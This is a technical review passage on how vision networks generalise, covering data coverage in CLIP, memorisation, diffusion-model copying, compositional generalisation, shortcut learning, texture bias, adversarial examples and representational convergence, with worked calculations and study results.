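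The formula predicted the errors from the neural recordings well. It also showed that similar accuracies can result from different geometry. In trained networks, the dimension of the concept manifolds rises steeply in the early layers and falls in the later ones, while the distance between their centres grows mainly near the end. In the macaque data, the dimension falls from a simulated first stage to V4 and then rises towards IT. The dimension is therefore lowest in V4, whereas in the networks it is highest in the corresponding layer. A stronger signal in V4 compensates for its low dimension.

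The recordings covered only 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, which could distort the comparison. With $M$ recorded neurons, the measured dimension $D(M)$ is related to the true dimension $D$ by $1/D(M) = 1/D + 1/M$, so a true dimension of 35 would appear as 29 with 168 neurons and 25 with 88. But the mismatch remained after Sorscher and colleagues reduced the network layers to the same numbers of dimensions. Their estimate for IT was about 12, against 35 for ResNet-50's features. The artificial objects may account for part of that gap, since the ResNet-50 figure comes from natural photographs.

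*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Areas of the visual cortex with higher few-shot accuracy mainly had greater distances between concept centres, whereas accuracy improved across the early and middle layers of networks because dimension rose. In both brains and networks, dimension tended to fall where the signal rose, so neither seems able to increase both freely.

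Most of these human results come from a network trained to predict brain activity, because the scans were noisy. The predicted activity correlated strongly with the measured activity but had a much higher signal-to-noise ratio. Some of the geometry may therefore come from the predicting network rather than the cortex. Still, the macaque recordings did not depend on such a network, and they also differ from artificial networks in how dimension changes along the hierarchy.

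## How much of the success is coverage in disguise

Large vision networks train on hundreds of millions of web images, which may include close matches for most test images. If so, the networks could owe much of their accuracy to these matches, as a nearest-example learner does, and less to the structure of natural data. A dataset could cover the tiny part of pixel space that popular test sets come from, even though no dataset can cover the whole space.

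Networks do better on test images that resemble their training images, but this doesn't show that their success comes from coverage, because a network that generalises would also do better on familiar inputs. Researchers can get better evidence by removing the close matches from the training data and retraining the network. If its accuracy collapses, the network depended on coverage, and if its accuracy survives, it generalised from more distant examples. The result can depend on what they count as a match, since removing near copies of the test images is a much weaker intervention than removing every image in the same style.

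### Removing near copies

CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, can classify a photograph without labelled examples. It computes a representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a beagle" for each category and picks the one closest to the photograph's representation. It also does well on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of the ImageNet categories, while networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs do badly. But LAION-400M, a collection of web images used to train public versions of CLIP, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of these drawings, while ImageNet's training photographs include near duplicates of 0.04% of them.

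In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their representations in a separate CLIP network. CLIP correctly classified 69% of test drawings that had a duplicate in LAION, but only 35% of those whose most similar LAION image had a cosine of 0.38.

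They then retrained CLIP. Their baseline dataset combined ImageNet's training photographs with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that photograph. The remaining data were therefore no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet is. They did the same for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and for four sets of photographs.

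| Images removed before training | Number removed | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Judging by the retrained network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, a network trained only on ImageNet should classify about 14% of the drawings correctly. CLIP's accuracy was 36 percentage points above that figure before the deletion and 31 points above it afterward, so the near matches account for only about 15% of CLIP's advantage.

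This is good evidence against the simplest form of the coverage explanation. However, the deletion left in any drawing of a dog that was different enough from the test drawings, and millions of drawings of other things.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also selected the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six test sets. CLIP did about as well after training on these as on the full 200 million. The less similar images therefore added surprisingly little to performance on these tests, even though the very closest images were mostly dispensable.

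### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, an overlapping group, later tested what happens without any drawings (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers that could sort the whole dataset. They found that at least 6.4% of the data left after the earlier deletions, more than 11 million images, were renditions.

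They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier confidently labeled as photographs, and compared it with networks trained on equally large datasets that included renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table gives average accuracies on the cleaned sets.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
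| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing drawings. CLIP still did far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, which shows that some of what it learns from photographs transfers to drawings. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, because about 2% of the images the classifier accepted as photographs were not photographs, which would amount to about a million images.

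Networks trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This suggests that CLIP learns many features from photographs and needs a moderate number of drawings to adapt them. The two experiments are compatible, because CLIP seems to need drawings in its training data but not a close match for each test drawing.

### How often a concept appears

A dataset can also cover some concepts much better than others. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests appeared in five pretraining datasets. They counted an image and its caption only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging network detected it in the image. They then compared these counts with the results of ten CLIP networks and 24 image generators.

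For CLIP, accuracy rose approximately in a straight line with the logarithm of the number $N$ of pretraining examples:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} N.$$

Suppose that going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept raises accuracy by ten percentage points. If each further gain of ten points takes ten times as many pictures, the next one requires 9,000 more and the one after that another 90,000. This trend persisted when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million, so near copies don't explain it. It also appeared in networks trained on 30 million synthetic images and captions.

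More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 new test images of 290 of the rarest, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP networks scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet, though the gap was narrower for the larger networks. A 2025 paper by Wiedemer and colleagues also links performance to how often concepts appear in pretraining data.

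These results undermine the claim that CLIP recognises concepts it has never encountered, but they don't show that it recognises familiar ones by coverage, because a network that has seen 10,000 beagles must still generalise to the next one. The shape of the curve doesn't distinguish coverage from generalisation either. If a learner copies the label of the nearest example in 40 dimensions, the distance to that example shrinks by about 5.6% with every tenfold increase in data. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples, that distance falls in almost a straight line from 100 examples to a million. But a learner that picks up common parts before rare ones, as in the Random Hierarchy Model, would also improve gradually.

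Rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. Telling a wormsnake from other snakes is harder than telling a dog from a truck, however many examples there are. CLIP must also connect the concept's name with its picture, and a rare name gives it few chances to learn that connection. Sorscher and colleagues found that five labelled photographs were enough to separate most pairs of new concepts in a network's feature space. A network may therefore have good features for a wormsnake and fail only because it hasn't learned what the word refers to.

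### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner may have to memorise rare examples to achieve the lowest possible error. He measured how far a learner has memorised a training example $(x_i, y_i)$ by the difference

$$\Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained with example } i] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained without it}],$$

where the probabilities reflect the randomness of training. The difference is close to 0 if the other examples already lead the network to the right label, and close to 1 if the network gets the example right only by having seen it.

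Suppose the concept "dog" includes 100,000 unusual varieties, each making up one in a million photographs, so that together they account for 10% of all photographs. In a training set of a million photographs, about 37% of these varieties will appear exactly once, and another 37% will not appear at all. The varieties that appear once account for about 3.7% of all photographs, and a learner that ignores single examples as probable mistakes could misclassify all of these. Fitting the single examples lets the learner get new photographs of the same varieties right, as long as they resemble the training example. Fitting a single example that really is a mistake does little harm, because few new photographs will be close to it.

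Memorising an example can therefore help a network generalise to other photographs of the same variety. But the argument assumes that the network can't infer the labels of rare varieties from the common ones. If an unusual dog consists of familiar parts, a network that recognises those parts may be able to label it without having seen that variety before.

### From stored examples to shared features

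Small artificial networks show how the same training procedure can store single examples when data are few and learn shared features when they are plentiful. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, trained networks to compress an input $x$ and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\, W^{\mathsf T} h + b).$$

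Each input had 10,000 features. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so about ten features were active in each input. All inputs were then rescaled to length 1. In the main experiments, $h$ had only two dimensions, far too few to represent the features separately.

With few training examples, the network placed their representations at the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example. A simple construction shows why this works. Two random examples hardly ever share an active feature, so suppose that none do. Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the examples, place their representations $h_1, \dots, h_T$ at the corners of a polygon of radius $r$, and set $W = \sum_j h_j x_j^{\mathsf T}$. For training input $x_k$, the network then computes

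$$W^{\mathsf T} h_k = \sum_j (h_j \cdot h_k)\, x_j.$$

The coefficient of the correct example is $r^2$, and the largest of the others is $r^2\cos(2\pi/T)$. A suitable negative bias reduces all the others to zero, and the network reproduces $x_k$ exactly if $r^2(1 - \cos(2\pi/T)) = 1$. The network has learned to identify its training examples but has learned nothing about the features.

This solution needs a larger radius as the dataset grows, because the corners move closer together. The radius has to be 1.2 with five examples and 22.5 with 100. A larger radius requires larger weights, which the training procedure penalised. Henighan and colleagues saw the representations grow longer at first, then shrink rapidly as the network stopped using this solution.

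With many examples, the network instead represented five of the 10,000 features as the corners of a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. It could then partly reconstruct new inputs that contained these five features. Between the two solutions, the error on new inputs rose and then fell again as the number of examples increased, which is a form of double descent.

The study includes two independent replications. Marius Hobbhahn found the same pattern in several other settings. Adam Jermyn found it too, but his networks switched to shared features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the Anthropic researchers could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied how often features were active. Networks with two-dimensional representations learned shared features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training data, which corresponds to about 10,000 examples in the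 original setting. Changing the penalty on large weights did not change this threshold.

If larger networks behave similarly, the switch would happen separately for each feature. One network could have a general feature for floppy ears, seen in millions of pictures, and a stored example of an unusual breed seen once. This is speculative, because Jermyn's networks are tiny and their features are independent by design. Repetition had a clearer effect, as the networks stored a single training example alongside the shared features when it appeared more than a few times, even in datasets large enough for generalisation.

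### Image generators that stop copying

Image generators make the difference between copying and generalising visible, because researchers can compare a generated picture with the training pictures. A diffusion model generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. If $x$ is a noisy image and the noise in each pixel has variance $\sigma^2$, the denoiser with the lowest possible training error is

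$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}},$$

a weighted average of the training images $x_i$. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the squared distances to the two nearest training images are 100 and 110. The nearer one then gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much weight. As the noise decreases, the average becomes practically identical to the nearest training image. A diffusion model that minimised its training error perfectly could therefore only generate copies, and every new image it produces is evidence that it did something else.

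In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of face photographs. With small sets, each network reproduced its own training photographs. With 100,000 photographs each, the two networks produced nearly the same face when they started from the same noise, and this face was in neither training set. Copying can't explain this agreement, since the two sets had no photographs in common. But both sets came from the same source, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks would handle a different kind of image.

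Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to an inductive bias towards oscillating patterns that follow the contours of the image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for this bias in convolutional generators, but transformers do not appear to form such patterns. Transformers' ability to generalise must therefore have a different explanation, at least in part.

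Convolutional generators have another way to produce new images. A unit in such a network may receive input from only a small patch, so it cannot compute the distance between the whole noisy image and a whole training image. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under this restriction, with the same rule applied at every position. It compares each patch with patches from every position in the training images, so different regions of a generated image can follow different training images. If each quarter of a picture could follow any of 1,000 training images, there would be $10^{12}$ combinations, although many would not fit together at the edges. The denoiser's output closely matched that of trained convolutional generators, including mistakes such as extra limbs, which occur because no single patch shows the whole body.

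This is a mixture of coverage and generalisation. The training images cover the patches, and the network generalises to new arrangements of them.

Whether a generator copies its training data also depends on how long it trains. Tony Bonnaire and colleagues reported in 2025 that the training time diffusion models need before they produce good new images hardly depends on dataset size, while the time until they start copying grows in proportion to it. Favero, who studied this in image generators and a simple artificial grammar, describes it as a race between memorisation and generalisation.

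A rough argument explains the proportionality. In the linear approximation used earlier for spectral bias, gradient descent removes each component $i$ of the error at a rate $\lambda_i$. If a pattern occurs in most training images, its $\lambda_i$ does not depend on the number of images. But a detail that occurs in only one of $P$ images contributes $1/P$ of the average loss, so its $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $1/P$, and learning it takes a time proportional to $P$. With ten times as many images, the period in which the network has learned the shared patterns but not the individual images ends about ten times later. Stopping training in that period gives a network that generalises, even if it has enough parameters to memorise every image.

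### New combinations of known attributes

Combinations of attributes are a stricter test of coverage, because it is easy to choose attributes with too many combinations for a dataset to cover. Twenty attributes, such as colour, shape and size, with ten values each have $10^{20}$ combinations, or 250 billion for every image in a dataset of 400 million. But they have only 200 values in total, so a dataset can easily include each value many times. In LAION-400M, most adjective-noun pairs never occur, even when both words are common.

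A network can handle unseen combinations if its representation is a sum with one term per attribute:

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the value of attribute $i$. Suppose a red square is at (0, 0) in feature space, a blue square at (1, 0) and a red circle at (0, 1). Changing red to blue adds (1, 0) and changing square to circle adds (0, 1), so a blue circle must be at (1, 1). In general, one starting combination and one example of each single change determine the position of every other combination. For twenty attributes with ten values, this takes $1 + 20 \times 9 = 181$ combinations.

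A readout trained on these examples can still fail. Suppose that changing square to circle adds (−1, 1) instead, so the red circle is at (−1, 1) and the blue circle is at (0, 1). Gradient descent on the red square, the blue square and the red circle converges to the border with the largest margin, a vertical line at 0.5, and the blue circle falls on the red side. Another border would classify all four correctly, since the two coordinates add up to 0 for red and 1 for blue, but gradient descent on the three examples does not converge to it. In the first version, the colour and shape changes were perpendicular, so the colour border was in the right place for both shapes.

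*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a general version of this for attributes with two values. The result concerns linear readouts trained by gradient descent on incomplete sets of combinations, either a minimal set like the one above or any set slightly larger than half of all combinations. If every such readout classifies all combinations correctly and they all assign the same probabilities, the representation must be a sum of one term per attribute, and changes in different attributes must be perpendicular. These two properties are also sufficient. Identical probabilities are a demanding requirement that real networks could meet only approximately.

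The theorem describes a suitable feature space but not how a network acquires one. An earlier study, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), trained ResNet-50 from scratch to recognise two attributes, such as the colour and identity of a digit. It withheld some combinations and varied the number of images separately from the number of combinations. When each attribute had three values and training paired each value with two of its three possible partners, accuracy was close to 100% on the combinations seen in training. On the withheld combinations, accuracy for digits fell by about 78%.

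Training on four times as many images of the same combinations did not close the gap. This result is less informative than it seems, because each value of one property in that experiment appeared with only one value of the other. If every red digit is a 3 and every 3 is red, a network can predict both labels from colour alone, and it cannot learn from more red 3s which property belongs to which label.

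Adding combinations was much more effective. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near chance when training included less than 10% of all combinations, 60–80% when it included between a quarter and three quarters, and above 90% on most datasets when it included more. With that much coverage, a sum of one term per attribute accounted for over 80% of the variance in the representations. In theory, two combinations per value are enough if the representation already has this form and its terms are linearly independent. Networks trained from scratch needed far more because they also had to learn the form. Three quarters of all combinations is quite dense coverage, and collecting that many would be impossible with twenty attributes. The accuracies may also be somewhat too high, since Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations.

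Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) are more optimistic. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, they found that larger networks and more data do lead to generalisation over tasks with shared parts, provided that the training data sufficiently cover the space of tasks. This condition probably explains most of the apparent disagreement. More data help if they add new combinations, as collecting more images from the web usually does, but not if they repeat combinations already in the training set.

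Pretrained networks have some of the required structure. Uselis and colleagues (2026) examined several versions of CLIP, the related SigLIP and the DINO family on artificial images with known attributes. Modelling each image's representation as a sum of one term per attribute accounted for 40–60% of the variance relevant to the attributes, against 12–42% for a random baseline. Changing different attributes shifted the representation in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine of about 0.1, against 0.32 in an untrained network. The researchers also trained linear readouts on 10% of the attribute combinations and tested them on others. Networks whose representations were closer to a sum were more accurate on the unseen combinations.

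This correlation supports the theory, but the experiment withheld the combinations only from the readouts. The networks may have seen similar combinations among their pretraining images. So the results are evidence that a readout can generalise from few combinations in such a feature space, but they don't show how many combinations the network needed to build that space.

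## When the learned concept is not the intended one

If the dogs in a training set nearly always appear with grass, a network can fit nearly all the examples by using grass to identify dogs. The inductive bias that lets it generalise from few examples can then favour this rule over the intended one. Researchers call this error shortcut learning. A test set from the same source will do little to reveal the error, because the dogs in it nearly always appear with grass too.

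### Dogs on grass

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 of other things. Grass appears in 95% of the dog photographs and 5% of the others. The rule "grass means dog" classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs correctly, so only the remaining 100 are evidence against it.

A large network can memorise the 100 photographs that break the grass rule as exceptions. Listing which 100 of the 2,000 they are takes about 570 bits, or 0.29 bits per photograph. A learner that chooses the shortest description will switch to the dog rule only when this list takes more bits than the dog rule would add. If the dog rule is 100,000 bits longer than the grass rule, the switch happens at about 350,000 photographs when grass agrees with the label 95% of the time, at 1.2 million when it agrees 99% of the time, and never when the agreement is perfect. As long as the learner keeps the grass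 rule, the memorised exceptions don't help it recognise a new dog on a beach.

Gradient descent gives grass a further advantage if grass is the stronger signal. Suppose a linear model has two features and is trained on labels of +1 for dogs and −1 for everything else. The grass feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. The dog feature always agrees with the label but is only +0.2 or −0.2. If the weights start at zero, the first step changes them in proportion to the average product of feature and label, which is 0.9 for grass and 0.2 for the dog feature. A dog on a beach, where the grass feature is −1, then gets a score proportional to 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.86, so the model classifies it as not a dog. After one step, the model classifies 95% of the training photographs correctly, but with squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 830 steps to classify the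 beach dogs correctly.

Sagawa and colleagues built a version of this problem from real photographs in 2019. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Networks trained in the usual way did well on average but misclassified many waterbirds over land.

### Texture and shape

Texture is a more subtle shortcut than a background, because fur really is part of a dog. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a style-transfer network to make 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a bear covered in clock faces. If a network chooses the shape category $n_s$ times and the texture category $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

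$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that people have a shape bias of 0.96. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) recounts that ResNet-50 typically chooses texture over shape on 70–80% of trials. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

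The cue-conflict test has several flaws. Style transfer puts the texture in the background as well as on the object, so there is more texture to detect. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the background texture raised networks' shape bias, although the networks and shapes were the same. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such pictures. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

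The shape bias score can also mislead because it doesn't measure overall accuracy. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. On average, convolutional networks got 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures right when choosing among all ImageNet categories, and about 20% and 30% right when choosing from a restricted set of answers. These averages correspond to shape biases of 16% and 40%, so the result depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows.

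In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) altered 800 photographs to weaken one kind of information at a time and compared the accuracy of networks with that of twenty people. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled the squares. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

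| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy when the squares making up each image were shuffled. A network that only added up evidence from small patches of texture would have lost little. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear.

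The comparison is somewhat uneven. They measured that smoothing left about 52% of the texture in place, whereas shuffling 36 squares left only 18% of the shape. The larger loss from shuffling may therefore partly reflect a stronger intervention. When they weakened two kinds of information at once, networks did best with shape left intact, which supports their conclusion. They also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture, so the favoured cue depends on the data as well as the architecture.

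### Where large vision models stand

CLIP came closest to people in every column of the table except colour, where EfficientNet, an older convolutional network, was marginally closer. Models that combine vision with language also have both shape and texture information available. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts could steer their answers towards either one without much effect on accuracy, and that neutral prompts often gave results similar to prompts favouring shape. *Low-Pass Filtering* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues reporting that networks now outperform people on some kinds of image corruption.

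Models are still less accurate on test images that differ from their training images. Even the very large ViT-22B was less accurate on ObjectNet than on the usual ImageNet images, and CLIP did poorly on drawings when trained only on photographs.

### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. High dimension makes this possible. Suppose a linear score $w \cdot x$ gives the logarithm of the odds that a photograph shows a dog. The photograph has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, and each weight is +0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by one brightness level out of 255, always in the direction that lowers the score, changes the score by

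$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

This divides the odds by about 366, so odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "dog" become almost 4 to 1 against. If the changes have random directions, they nearly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.015. The ratio between the two changes in score is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$, and it grows with the number of dimensions. Camera noise of the same size is harmless because it almost never lines up with the weights.

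Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2014. Deep networks are nonlinear overall but often close to linear over such short distances. The geometry shows how small changes can add up, but it doesn't explain why training leaves a network sensitive to them. Researchers have proposed at least three reasons.

In the first account, the network uses patterns that predict the category but that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They slightly altered photographs until a network assigned them to another category, relabeled them with that category, and trained a second network on them. The new labels looked wrong to people, but the second network classified ordinary test photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the categories.

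According to the second account, adversarial examples arise from directions that lead off the manifold of natural photographs. Training photographs vary substantially in few directions, so they barely constrain the score in the others. The network that Mitchell and Bowers trained on even binary numbers is an extreme case. The last digit was always 0, so the weights attached to that input stayed at their random starting values. An attacker could exploit such weights, but because they are random, they would contain no information about categories. This account alone therefore doesn't explain Ilyas and colleagues' result.

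The third account starts from the observation that networks may represent more features than they have dimensions, as in the pentagon of five features in a two-dimensional space. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading feature $j$ from the representation $h$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

When features have overlapping directions, the reading for one includes interference from the others that are active. If five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, so two active neighbours produce a false reading of 0.62 for the feature between them. In 512 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by only 0.044, but 23 active features with overlaps of that size and the same sign would be enough for a false reading of 1. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between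 Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that natural inputs keep interference manageable because they activate few features at once, while an attacker can produce combinations that never occur naturally. As evidence of crowding, it notes that ResNet-18 classifies images into 1,000 categories using 512 dimensions. This is weak evidence, because 120 of those categories are dog breeds, which can share many features.

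*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers more direct support. Ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as networks trained to resist adversarial examples, and altered inputs activated many interfering features at once. However, this training also changes much else in a network, so the lower interference may be a side effect. The three accounts could all be partly right, but only the first has support from an experiment whose result would be hard to explain if the account were false.

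### Far from the training data

Adversarial examples are close to real photographs. For inputs far from all the training data, Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that output is the share of each category in the training data. A network trained on equal numbers of photographs from 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds, would drift towards giving each category a probability of 0.1%, and the dog breeds a total of 12%.

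Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets of images and text. They measured each test set's difference from the training data by how easily a simple classifier could tell the two apart. The greater the difference, the closer the networks' outputs came to the constant.

Their explanation follows from the readout formula, $s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$. The later layers of a trained network respond mainly to the directions in which training representations vary. Representations of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. When $h$ is close to zero, the scores depend almost entirely on the constants $b_c$ and those of earlier layers, which together give roughly the best constant answer, meaning the best one that ignores the input. This can make a network cautious when wrong answers are penalized heavily. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one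 loses 4 and abstaining earns 0, the best constant choice is to abstain unless one category makes up more than 80% of the data. Networks trained to predict these points abstained more readily on unfamiliar inputs.

The drift toward a constant output has known exceptions. Adversarially altered digits produced larger representations than ordinary ones and moved the outputs away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages behaved as expected on blurred faces, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The results are also averages over whole test sets, so a network can still give confident wrong answers on individual inputs. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews in the shifted test set, which may have exaggerated the effect.

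There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on a network's confidence. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that scaling up almost any input far enough makes a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs) assign a probability close to 1 to one category. This matters less for photographs than for data without an upper limit, because pixel values have one.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A shortcut is a concept that happens to differ from the human one. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis implies that such differences should be limited. In his Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he defines an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas summarise the information about its molecules that is available far away.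 According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a condition under which one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, chosen so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once its value is known. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever Bob chose, if and only if $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone each determine hers. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable, so Alice's must be computable from each alone.

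The temperature of a gas approximately meets these conditions, because two distant regions share it and have little else in common. It is less clear whether "dog" does. Let $X_1$ be the front half of a dog in a photograph and $X_2$ the back half. Each half may reveal the breed, but the halves also share coat colour and lighting, so they are not independent once the breed is known. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a suitable variable does not always exist. The theorem gives a precise condition for translation but does not show that everyday concepts meet it.

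The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures disagreement in average bits. Two yes-or-no concepts that differ on one input in a million differ by at most about 0.00002 bits, so this average is a very poor measure of disagreement on rare inputs.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks will converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. In one test, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network's feature space and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was higher for better language models.

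Two artefacts can inflate such comparisons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated representations. Researchers also tend to compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled pairs reached. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

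An image's nearest neighbour tends to resemble it more closely in a larger collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a beagle may be any other animal, while among millions it is probably a very similar beagle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million images.

| Shared neighbours, vision network and language model | 1,024 images | 15 million images |
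|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour only | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 13.5% | 0.8% |

Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still shared 35–62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so having more candidates doesn't alone explain the decline. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of all images, agreement between images and text stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is agreement on broad categories. Recent language models didn't continue the upward trend on reasoning benchmarks either.

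An overlap of 0.8% is still about 12,000 times what would be expected by chance. Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800, which would be right for a million images. Their other evidence for disagreement within categories is less clear. Using long captions for ImageNet photographs, they compared the rank order of distances in two feature spaces. Within categories, the agreement between images and text was 77–85% of the agreement between vision networks. For the centres of the categories, it was 84% (0.79 against 0.94), so by this measure the fine structure matched about as well as the coarse structure.

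*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the scale at which models are compared from whether distances count. For each model, it connects all inputs by the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. This measure covers the whole dataset but ignores the lengths of the links. It also rose with model size after calibration, while agreement that also required similar distances was much weaker. That agreement was weaker partly because of how it is defined. At the paper's "moderate" setting, a shared link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for only 0.00007 of a full match.

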